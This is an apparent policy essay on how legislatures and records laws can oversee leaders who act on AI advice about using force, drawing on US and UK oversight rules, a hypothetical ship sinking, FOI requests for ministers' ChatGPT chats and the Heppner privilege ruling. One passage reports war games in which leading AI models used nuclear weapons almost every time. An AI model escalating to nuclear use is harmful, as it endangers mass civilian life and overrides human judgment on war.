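Parliament can still remove a leader who acts on AI advice. It could vote out the prime minister who sank the cable ship, but MPs might struggle to work out whether they should. If her only reason for the attack is that the system classified the ship as a minelayer, MPs who ask why it did so will learn only as much as she knows. A chatbot would have given her reasons to repeat, but a leader who repeats someone else's argument often can't answer follow-up questions about it, while a minister who has spent a week arguing with officials usually can.

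MPs might also never learn that she had consulted an AI system. If they did, the company behind it might refuse to hand over test results or training data that its competitors would like to see. Most MPs would not know what to ask the company. They would probably learn more by asking how many of the system's past alarms had been false than by spending an afternoon on how neural networks work.

### The double black box

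In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the title phrase to describe the combination of secret institutions and opaque software. The outer box is the secrecy that already surrounds national security decisions. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers all have to get past the secrecy first, and even then the officials who followed the AI's advice may not understand it.

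*Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book published by the Miller Center, describes how AI would affect the people who do the checking. Government lawyers would struggle to trace what data a contractor had used to train a system, and so whether anyone had obtained that data illegally. Even without AI, the office that heads the US intelligence agencies once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises them. Deeks also expects "double unaccountability", because outsiders often cannot tell whether the military or the CIA carried out an American drone strike, and AI adds developers and trainers to the list of people who might be at fault.

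For advice to leaders, the outer box is probably the bigger problem. Committees can test a general's advice by questioning him, comparing his account with other people's and checking his facts. They could test a model's advice in much the same way, and could also ask it the same question a hundred times. But they first have to know that a model was used. The MPs who looked into the football ban in Birmingham needed to know whether anyone had used Copilot, not how it worked. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, notes that Congress will not necessarily know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

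The inner box matters more when a system repeats the same kind of mistake. Suppose the navy's software overrates the threat from every slow-moving ship. A committee that examined only the cable ship would find one wrong answer but couldn't tell that it was part of a pattern. To find the pattern, it would need test results and records of other cases, many of which the company or the navy would hold.

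### What American overseers can demand

The House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee, and the law requires the president to keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees also help set the agencies' budgets and can issue subpoenas. With enough time, they can find out a great deal. Between 2009 and 2014, Senate staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's interrogation of prisoners, and concluded that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how well its methods worked. By the time the committee published its summary, the president who had approved the programme had been out of office for almost six years.

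The strictest rules apply to covert action, meaning operations intended to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees before the operation begins, though in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders. A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened. Congress made this law in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Ronald Reagan signed a finding to cover a missile shipment to Iran that had already taken place, and his national security adviser later destroyed the document.

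A finding makes it hard for a president to deny having made the decision. But it doesn't have to describe how he made it, so Congress could know what he had ordered and his stated reasons without learning that a chatbot had suggested it. An ordinary military attack doesn't require a finding. If the United States had sunk the cable ship, the president would instead have had to report to Congress within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. That report must cover the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration of the fighting, but it can leave out the advice.

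Inspectors general work inside the government. Those who cover the intelligence agencies can demand documents and interview employees at both the agencies and their contractors, which helps when a company made the software. An agency head can stop some investigations to protect vital security interests but has to tell the intelligence committees. The president can dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

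Overseers may also have no authority over the president's own conversations. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged the complaint credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that the call was not an intelligence activity, so the law did not require anyone to forward the complaint to Congress. Congress still obtained it after a public row, and the House impeached Trump.

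Under the Justice Department's reasoning, an inspector general could examine a model built into a CIA system but probably not a president's exchange with Grok in the Oval Office. Overseers would then know least about the AI advice closest to the decision. The public learned of Trump's questions about Venezuela from officials who talked to a magazine.

Individual legislators can ask questions too, but they have little power to make anyone answer. A senator acting alone, for example, cannot issue a subpoena. In June 2026, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's plan to revise its rules on autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), the letter contained six questions, including how the new rules would stop AI-enabled systems from killing American troops by mistake, and he asked for replies within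 two weeks.

### Extending the covert-action rules to AI

Deeks wants Congress to pass a statute on high-risk uses of AI in national security, modelled on the covert-action law. In a lecture summarised in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she suggested that the statute should require the president to sign off on such uses. She favours this approach partly because people who disagree about what AI should be allowed to do may still agree on a procedure. If Congress can't pass a full statute, she would settle for regular reports to Congress, like those it receives on offensive cyber operations. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and a process for government lawyers and agencies to review risky tools before anyone uses them.

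Patel doubts that the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event with a beginning, but a command system may run all day and produce thousands of outputs, so Congress would have to decide which ones it wanted to hear about. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate any information they received. Deeks's book is similarly pessimistic. It describes Congress as "woefully undereducated about AI", at least before mid-2023, and cites a commission whose staff met officials who freely admitted that they did not understand the basic concepts.

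The first objection is much weaker for decisions to go to war, because these are distinct events and Congress wouldn't need to follow every output of every system. A president who signs a finding or sends a 48-hour report could add a paragraph stating whether an AI system had assessed the threat or recommended the attack, which system, and whether any official had disagreed. The paragraph wouldn't reveal whether the president was lying, but lying to Congress in writing is riskier than saying nothing. It also seems possible to fix the lack of expertise, because committees can hire engineers.

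Deeks also looks beyond the usual overseers to allied governments and technology companies. Allies often know which tools the American military is using, and can refuse to take part in operations that rely on a system they distrust. Companies know how their products work and can object to particular uses. One company tried to restrain the government less than a year after Patel doubted that companies would, given how eagerly they were promoting AI for national security.

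### What the British committee can see

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. They oversee MI5, MI6, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and some intelligence work elsewhere in government, and they hear most of their evidence in secret. They can look into a particular operation only under certain conditions, usually that they and the prime minister agree it is over and of significant national interest. Ministers can withhold some sensitive material, and the prime minister can have passages cut from a report before Parliament sees it.

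The committee ran into these limits after a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in August 2015. It investigated the intelligence about the threat he posed and saw many of the agencies' reports. But the government would not show it the papers officials had given ministers. The committee complained in 2017 that without those papers it could not be sure it had established the facts.

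AI advice would make that refusal more damaging. The raw intelligence on the cable ship could have been sound, but a system might have introduced the error when summarising it, or an aide might have done so when cutting the summary to one page. A committee that saw the intelligence but not the page on the prime minister's desk would conclude that the agencies had done their job and miss the mistake.

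The case might not reach this committee. If the assessment came from the navy's planning system, the case would fall mainly to the Commons Defence Committee, which normally has far less access to secret material. Neither committee would clearly be responsible for examining the prime minister's use of a chatbot on her own phone.

Overseers can ask about AI before anything goes wrong. Australia's inspector-general of intelligence reported on how the country's agencies use it, and found that many were setting up boards to govern it and paying attention to bias. Sarah Logan, a political scientist, mentions that review in a brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's collection of recommendations to the Australian government. She thinks the agencies should worry as much about the tools' accuracy as about bias.

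### Would a model's answer pass as intelligence analysis?

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for the advice that American intelligence agencies give. It dates from 2007, took its present form in 2015, and grew out of the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessments of Iraq's weapons. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine more detailed standards of tradecraft. The following table compares the most relevant of these with what a language model can do.

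| What the directive asks for | What a model can supply | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The quality and credibility of sources | Citations, if it can search documents | The origin of claims it learned in training |
| The degree of uncertainty, and its causes | A probability and an explanation | Evidence that such probabilities have been right before |
| A line between information and assumptions | Clear labels for each | A check that the "information" is true |
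| Alternative explanations | Several, within seconds | Someone who believes one of them and will argue for it |
| An account of any change from earlier judgments | A comparison, if it has the earlier text | Whether new evidence, new wording or a new model caused the change |

A good model with access to the right documents could produce a paper that appeared to meet most of these standards, and might do it better than a tired analyst. Overseers would therefore have to check more than whether the paper appeared to comply. The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95. A model can use these terms correctly in a sentence even if its forecasts don't come true at those rates. An agency can check this by scoring a few hundred forecasts against what happened, but only for the kinds of questions whose outcomes regularly become known, which excludes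 most questions about starting a war.

Sources are a harder problem. Logan points out that companies collect most of the data behind language models, and that agencies cannot easily examine it for errors or signs of tampering by foreign governments. Much of the data is also in English, which makes it a poor basis for judging public opinion in countries where few people write in English. The language gap matters less now that models handle many languages well, but a model's fluency doesn't help an analyst trace where a claim came from.

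The worst step in the cable ship case was a human one, when the prime minister's adviser dropped the 80 per cent figure. An American analyst who did the same would have broken the directive's rule on uncertainty, and a reviewer could have pointed to that rule.

The standards bind the agencies but not presidents or chatbots. If the CIA had written a paper on how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, it would have had to describe its sources and consider other outcomes, such as fighting between armed groups. Grok's forecast was right, but nobody had to review it, and no one in the government would have had to defend it if it had been wrong.

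### The American rules in late 2026

The main American policy on AI in national security is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In a paragraph about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, it makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". That clause doesn't require anyone to explain why they followed a machine's advice to attack. By its own terms, the memorandum also creates no rights that a person could enforce in court against the government.

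Trump's memorandum replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden. The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had told agencies to catalogue and monitor their high-impact uses of AI. According to Patel, the Biden rules required annual inventories of those uses, and yearly reports from oversight staff with public versions where possible. The inventories were not public, but they gave an inspector general or a committee a list to start from. Trump's memorandum revoked the Biden rules and ordered a new governance policy, with its own reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both within 90 days.

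Experts disagree about how much has changed. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn after the administration had given companies a fairly free hand. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, he approves of the emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. For overseers, EPIC has the better case, because a list of the systems commanders use is much more useful than a general statement that commanders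 are accountable.

Hegseth also had until early September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it covers weapons, not the software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Officials seem to have assumed that a system that only advises leaves human judgment intact.

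Congress may go further in regulating military AI. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. These records and reports would help overseers more than any statement of principle, because overseers could request them. Two senior Democrats wrote most of the text and the Republican majority accepted it, so the idea has support in both parties.

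The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A president who asked an AI system whether to launch, and then decided personally, could argue that the ban did not apply. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version, so the two chambers had not yet agreed on a law.

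### Who decides what the military may do with AI

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the American military "AI-first". One of its main projects was to develop AI agents for planning campaigns and directing strikes. The strategy also called for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. This leaves little time to test them, and the model behind a decision could be out of service before anyone investigates. Suppliers would have to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use".

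Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitors. In his memorandum, Trump has since told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One of those policies bars suppliers from disabling or restricting a system without the government's approval. So Patel was wrong to doubt that a company would try to restrain the government, but right that it would have little success. Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author, thinks the dispute did not settle who should decide what the military may lawfully do with AI, and that Congress should decide.

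During the dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that using AI to make judgments about war and peace "detaches responsibility" from military officials and ultimately from the president. It also cited war games in which leading AI models used nuclear weapons almost every time. Cato's warning goes beyond the dispute, since an AI adviser in the Oval Office could cause the loss of responsibility it fears without breaking either limit. Cato is also too quick to conclude that responsibility is lost. A president who follows AI advice is still responsible for the war, and Congress can still impeach him for it, though he may lose the ability to explain his decision.

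The public seems to share the worry. In the February survey for ITIF, 79 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force, and 75 per cent said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. People were much less sure whom to trust with decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most common choice, with only 22 per cent, while the military and AI companies had 14 per cent each and a quarter did not know. More than half had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, so these opinions could easily change.

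### Could logged advice make leaders more answerable?

Leaders have long taken advice that left no record. In 2004 an official British review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons criticised Tony Blair's government for making decisions informally, often without written papers for the whole cabinet. An AI adviser can store every word of an exchange. If somebody keeps that log and overseers can obtain it, they may learn more than they could about an unrecorded conversation.

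The log would be especially revealing about the leader's side of the conversation, showing whether the prime minister had asked what the ship was doing or had asked for the best case for sinking it. A general recalling the same conversation might shade his account to protect her or himself. The log would also show that she had received a warning, which she could otherwise claim to have forgotten.

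But a log of what the system produced doesn't show how much it influenced her. Erskine and Jenny Davis, in another of the briefs that Erskine collected, accept that AI outputs are easy to document, and note that organisations can then point to them as the deciding factor. An inquiry could give a stored answer too much weight because it is the only thing in writing, and overlook the phone call that settled the matter. Davis and Erskine add that nobody can audit every step by which a machine-learning system reached its output.

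Leaders will also adapt to logging. One who expects a committee to read her log can ask only careful questions on the official system and save the frank ones for a private phone, or return to informal meetings without minutes. Logging would probably make leaders more answerable where they have no choice of tool, as in a military planning system, and much less so where they can move the conversation elsewhere. A partial record is still better than none, as long as the committee remembers that it is incomplete.

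### Settling in advance who will answer

Erskine's recommendations come from an Australian National University project that Australia's defence department funded from 2022 to 2025. She asks governments to state explicitly that AI advice neither redirects nor dilutes the responsibility of leaders and legislatures for going to war. She also wants governments to teach leaders how such systems work and to avoid designs that make software seem like a person. These measures cost little and address the false belief she calls misplaced responsibility, but stating that leaders are responsible doesn't give a parliament any new way to get information.

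Other members of the project propose more practical changes. Deeks wants governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors, following the model of civilian casualty reviews. Deeks also wants contracts that let governments see a supplier's training data and the system's known limits, which would weaken the excuse that they can't answer questions because of the vendor's secrets. Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Mitja Sienknecht ask for rules that settle who is accountable if something goes wrong.

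Sienknecht also proposes an AI oversight body of lawyers, ethicists, engineers, developers and decision-makers, which would advise on the use of force and provide a form of democratic oversight. The survey suggests that people might trust such a body slightly more than the alternatives. But a body that had advised the prime minister on the cable ship could hardly judge her decision impartially afterwards, and its members would include people from the industry that made the system. An advisory body inside government and a separate committee that answers to Parliament would work better.

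Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on strikes. They want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI proposes targets or recommends lethal force. People would review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the military would keep logs and the model's written reasoning. That reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, but an investigator can still use it to see what the officer read.

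Human review seems feasible even at the pace of the war with Iran, when American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could do in a day by working eight hours each. Even if several stages each needed their own reviewers, a large military could staff them. Ten minutes may be too short for a difficult target, but staffing seems to be at least as much of an obstacle as time.

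A person named in advance as responsible needs the authority to say no. If the military picks a junior officer who cannot delay a strike or get more staff, it will have appointed someone to take the blame. For the decision to go to war, everyone already knows that the leader is responsible, and the useful rule would require her to tell the legislature what advice she had, including any from AI.

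## Whether a record of the advice exists, and who can obtain it

A leader who has to tell the legislature what advice an AI gave her could forget some of it or leave some out. Others can check what she says only if a copy of the exchange exists and the law lets them see it. Both conditions depend on choices made long before the crisis, such as which account an aide uses and how soon a company deletes old chats.

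### What a full log contains

An interaction log is the stored record of what someone typed into an AI system, what it answered, and under which model and settings. A complete log for the cable ship might contain the following:

| Part of the log | Example |
|---|---|
| User and time | A duty aide, at 02:14 |
| Prompt | "Is this ship laying mines?", with any earlier messages in the chat |
| Hidden instructions | The navy's standing instruction to answer in under 100 words |
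| Documents retrieved | A radar track and an entry from a register of ships |
| Model version | The exact release, not only the product's name |
| Settings | How much randomness the software allowed, and whether it could search the web |
| Every answer | The one the aide used and the two she discarded |

A chatbot user normally sees only their prompt and the answer. The software adds hidden instructions, written by the chatbot company or its customer, to every conversation. It may also fetch documents for the model, so an answer can depend on, for example, a radar report that the user never opened.

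Users can download part of the record. An export from ChatGPT contains the chat history, a file of technical data and any attachments. It leaves out the hidden instructions OpenAI gives the model, so an inquiry would have to ask the company for those. A navy that runs a model on its own computers can store everything if it sets this up before the crisis.

### How the log gets lost

If the aide uses her own ChatGPT account instead of the official system, the government has no copy of the chat. If she deletes it, OpenAI will normally erase it within about a month, but a court can order the company to keep it. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats because The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company and wanted them as evidence. The court lifted the order that autumn.

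The aide might also write "the ship is laying mines" in a briefing without mentioning the chatbot. Her colleagues could then keep every official document and still have no sign that she had used it. West Midlands Police had the emails that passed on the imaginary West Ham match, but its chief constable learned only four months later that the match came from Copilot.

Official tools can also leave no record. In April 2025 New Scientist reported that thousands of British civil servants were using a government chatbot called Redbox, and that departments said they did not retain the prompts. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at a London law firm, found this surprising, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Some customers also sign contracts under which the AI company keeps no copy, usually to protect secrets. This is sensible if the customer keeps its own log,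 but otherwise there is no record of the advice.

Even a complete log may outlast the model that produced the answers. Companies replace their models every few months and eventually switch off the old ones. An investigator can then read the logged answer but can't put the question to the same model again. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this helps investigators only if the company also lets them run those models.

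### What American agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires US departments and agencies, including the Pentagon and the CIA, to document their decisions. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which supervises this, issued a memo on chatbots and similar tools, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Its main point is that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer is a record depends on what officials do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it with colleagues or saving it in an agency system.

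In one of the memo's examples, an employee asks an AI system questions for a policy paper, then changes the paper's subject and never uses the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, even if she stored it in case she needed it again. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* drew attention to this exception for "personal convenience".

The exception is reasonable for policy papers, since important questions would be hard to find if an agency had to file every idle one. It works less well for advice on using force. If a naval officer pastes a model's answer into an assessment and circulates it, the answer is almost certainly a record. If he reads the answer, feels reassured and says nothing, he has arguably relied on it in a decision without anyone else knowing.

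Rejected warnings are a bigger problem, because the National Archives lists results that an agency "does not act upon" among the things that are probably not records. An officer who dismissed a warning that the ship might be a cable layer could claim that he had not acted on the answer. That would be a poor reading of a law meant to document decisions, because rejecting a warning is part of deciding to attack. But each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record, and the officer would probably be the first to apply the rule.

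Agencies may also delete an "intermediary" record, meaning one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The general schedule that allows this excludes material needed as evidence of decision-making, so it should not cover a chat about sinking a ship, even if the chat led to a briefing. An aide clearing out old files may not know about the exclusion and may delete the chat anyway.

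Under the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that ChatGPT or Claude merely stores, so the only copy of an exchange could belong to a company, and the agency would have no duty to retrieve it. Commercial AI products are not federal records either, so the Act does not require anyone to preserve the model. An audit trail, the system's running list of queries and results, can become a record when an agency uses it in an investigation, but the agency may have deleted it by then.

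### The president's own records

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers the White House. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal, when it had fought to stop Richard Nixon from destroying his tapes. Under the Act, material that presidents and their staff create or receive as part of their official duties belongs to the United States. A president who wants to throw any of it away must first get the written views of the archivist, who heads the National Archives.

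On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act was unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The executive branch by custom treats the office's opinions as binding. On 2 April, the White House counsel issued new guidance telling staff to preserve their work, but to keep text messages only if these were the sole record of an official decision or action, or contained information not available elsewhere.

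Historians and watchdog groups sued. On 20 May, Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026) that the Presidential Records Act is probably constitutional. He ordered White House staff to comply with it while the case continues. Bates noted that every president, including Trump in his first term, had followed the Act for nearly fifty years. He also doubted that individual staff members could reliably tell which messages were worth keeping.

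The order does not bind the president or the vice-president, because courts generally avoid giving a president direct orders about his official duties. The government appealed, and former archivists asked the appeals court to uphold the law, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that at the hearing on 16 October the judges pressed the government's lawyer on where a president's power over his own papers ends. They had apparently not ruled by early December.

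This protection is weakest for exchanges like Trump's reported questions to Grok about Venezuela. A president's exchange with a chatbot about capturing a foreign leader is official business, so it is very probably a presidential record. But the plaintiffs persuaded Bates that three kinds of records were at particular risk: electronic records on personal devices, records the president creates himself, and records he discards. An exchange with Grok in the Oval Office could belong to all three. An aide who received Grok's answer from Trump would have to preserve it, but Bates's order would do little if Trump read the answer on Elon Musk's phone and handed the phone back.

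A 2014 rule might also not cover chatbots. It bars the president and White House staff from creating records on unofficial messaging accounts unless they copy the records to an official account, normally within 20 days. But the law defines electronic messages as those used for communicating "between individuals", and Grok is not an individual. The exchange would still be a presidential record, but the clearest requirement to copy it might not apply.

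Even if the White House kept the exchange, the public probably couldn't request it until January 2034, because presidential records normally open to requests five years after a president leaves office. A president can extend this to twelve years, which for Trump would be 2041, for some categories of records, including confidential advice between the president and his advisers. To use that category for the Venezuela exchange, Trump would have to maintain that Grok was one of his advisers. He might instead use the category for secret foreign policy material, which doesn't depend on whether Grok was an adviser. A congressional committee or a court could obtain the exchange sooner.

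### What British ministers must keep

Britain's Public Records Act of 1958 makes departments responsible for selecting records that deserve permanent preservation, with guidance from the National Archives, which usually receives them after 20 years. The Act does much less to control what happens to records before then. In 2022 the High Court rejected campaigners' challenge to ministers' use of private WhatsApp accounts and disappearing messages, ruling that the Act did not oblige ministers to keep every such message until archivists could consider it.

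Under Cabinet Office guidance from 2023, ministers and officials who conduct government business by private email, text message or WhatsApp should copy significant exchanges to official systems. The guidance was clearly written for messages between people, but advice to sink a ship would be significant even if it came from an AI. The weakness is that the official record would depend on the prime minister copying the advice over herself.

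The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information in Britain, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that people can request both the prompts and the output when public officials use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority has to search it, and it should move official material into its own records system. An authority can't withhold an AI's answer merely because it is wrong. Deliberately destroying a record to prevent its release is a crime once someone has requested it, but it normally isn't a crime to delete a chat the day after using it if no one has asked for it yet.

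### The minister who said he used ChatGPT

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the website PoliticsHome in January 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and found it "a very good tutor". New Scientist then made a series of requests to test whether his chats were public, and the outcome depended heavily on how the requests were worded.

A request made on 14 January was for the full history of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT account, in ChatGPT's export format. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld it because the export mixed official and personal chats, and officials calculated that separating them would cost more than £600, the limit above which a central government department may refuse a request (*Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). A new request on 11 February was only for a plain text copy of what Kyle had asked ChatGPT as secretary of state and what it had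 answered. The department disclosed those exchanges a month later (*Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

Kyle's prompts were mild. He had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. The reasons ChatGPT suggested for slow adoption included limited awareness, worries about regulation and a lack of government support. A spokesperson responded that Kyle's use of the tool did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. The prompts don't show what he did with the answers, so they can't confirm or refute that claim.

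The release was unusual because earlier requests for ministers' search histories had failed, as The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains. The reasoning was that a search does not produce new information, whereas a chatbot writes something new each time. A minister who asks both the same question may therefore leave a public record in ChatGPT but not in Google. This distinction is becoming hard to defend now that search engines also write answers.

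Other people copied the request, with much less success. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that it held official exchanges between four other ministers and AI systems, but withheld them (*ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT*, 2025). In another response it stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Both statements could be true, because the first answered a request that also covered other AI systems, and the second a request about ChatGPT alone. A request limited to ministers' government email accounts found nothing (*ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails*, 2025). The department also withheld its emails about New Scientist's questions (*Emails and messages relating to a media query*, 2025).

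Somebody also asked for the chatbot records of ministers across the government. In the department's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), officials refused because even checking whether they held the information would take more than 24 hours of work. They suggested naming a minister, a chatbot and a range of dates, but to do that a requester must already know roughly who asked what, and when. Kyle's chats became public because he had told an interviewer about them.

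American local governments have released far more. In 2025 a reporter for Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in Washington state, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham under the state's public records law. Officials had used the chatbot for letters, emails to residents and policy documents. Bulk release is therefore possible, though none of these logs involved military secrets.

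Sweden would be an interesting test because its prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has described using chatbots, and its constitution gives everyone a right to see official documents. A draft or note generally becomes an official document only when somebody files it or sends it out. Kristersson's office could argue that his prompts were private notes, but a journalist could reply that they became official documents when he sent them to a company in California.

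Official practice has changed slowly. The Scottish Government (2025) confirmed that it issued no new guidance to ministers or officials on ChatGPT in the weeks after the Kyle story. Lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran warned that Ireland's freedom of information act could also cover officials' chats with AI tools, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025).

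### Secrecy and confidential advice

A government that holds the cable ship log would have several grounds for refusing to release it. Most of these grounds exist to protect people who give advice, and some apply better than others when the advice comes from a machine.

American officials may classify information that the government owns or controls if its release could damage national security. This applies regardless of who or what wrote it, so a model's estimate of an enemy fleet's position can be as secret as an admiral's. The entire log of a military planning system would probably be classified, and only overseers and courts with the right clearances could read it. Classifying a leader's prompts to a public chatbot would be more awkward. The government could still argue that publishing them would do harm, but it would have to admit that the leader had already given the secret to a company.

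Executive privilege allows an American president to withhold confidential communications about his decisions from Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), but ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial. The court reasoned in part that advisers will be less frank if they expect their words to become public. That reasoning doesn't justify keeping a chatbot's answers secret, because a chatbot has no career to protect.

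But the court also wanted presidents to be free to explore alternatives in private, and a president's questions show him doing that. If he asks which cities an enemy would strike first, publishing the question reveals what he feared. A court that took this seriously would probably protect the questions, along with any answers that revealed them. Congress could reply that he gave up his privacy by typing into a commercial service. That argument would be much weaker if the model ran on a government system.

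Internal deliberation is also protected at lower levels of government. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal and interagency memos that discuss a decision before it is made. Courts have extended this to memos from outside consultants, reasoning that a hired expert does the same job as an employee. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to documents that Native American tribes had sent the government about water allocation, because the tribes were arguing for their own share.

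An agency's own chatbot looks more like the consultant. A chatbot whose maker wants something from the government is a harder case, especially if the official asks it about the maker's business. The agency could avoid the problem by calling the model a tool and claiming protection only for the official's notes. That position fits the view that the official bears full responsibility for the decision, though agencies may be less willing to take that view in other settings.

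British law protects government policymaking and the frank exchange of views, but officials usually have to weigh this protection against the public interest in disclosure. Publishing a chatbot's answers won't make its later answers less frank, but it could make a minister more reluctant to ask basic questions. Ministers should be able to ask, rather than pretend to know, what a term like "quantum" means.

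### A chatbot is not a lawyer

The most direct ruling on AI so far concerns the privilege between lawyers and their clients. Bradley Heppner, an American executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and took devices holding about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers argued that prosecutors should not be allowed to read the documents.

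Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed, and explained why a week later. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, found that the exchanges failed at least two of these tests and perhaps all three:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", in this case with a professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.
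- The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to others, including government regulators.
- Heppner did not write to Claude to obtain legal advice. Because his lawyers had not told him to use it, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, not whether he later shared the results with them, and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff thought this point was perhaps closer.

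Heppner did not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards. Information his lawyers had given him lost its protection when he typed it into Claude. Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case, because Heppner acted on his own.

The ruling comes from one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an expert working as the lawyers' agent. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the ruling doesn't settle whether the result would be the same for a private AI tool, or one with a different privacy policy. The foundation also contrasts the ruling with one from Michigan, where a federal court protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself.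 But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some AI services that companies buy for their staff, because those services also let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

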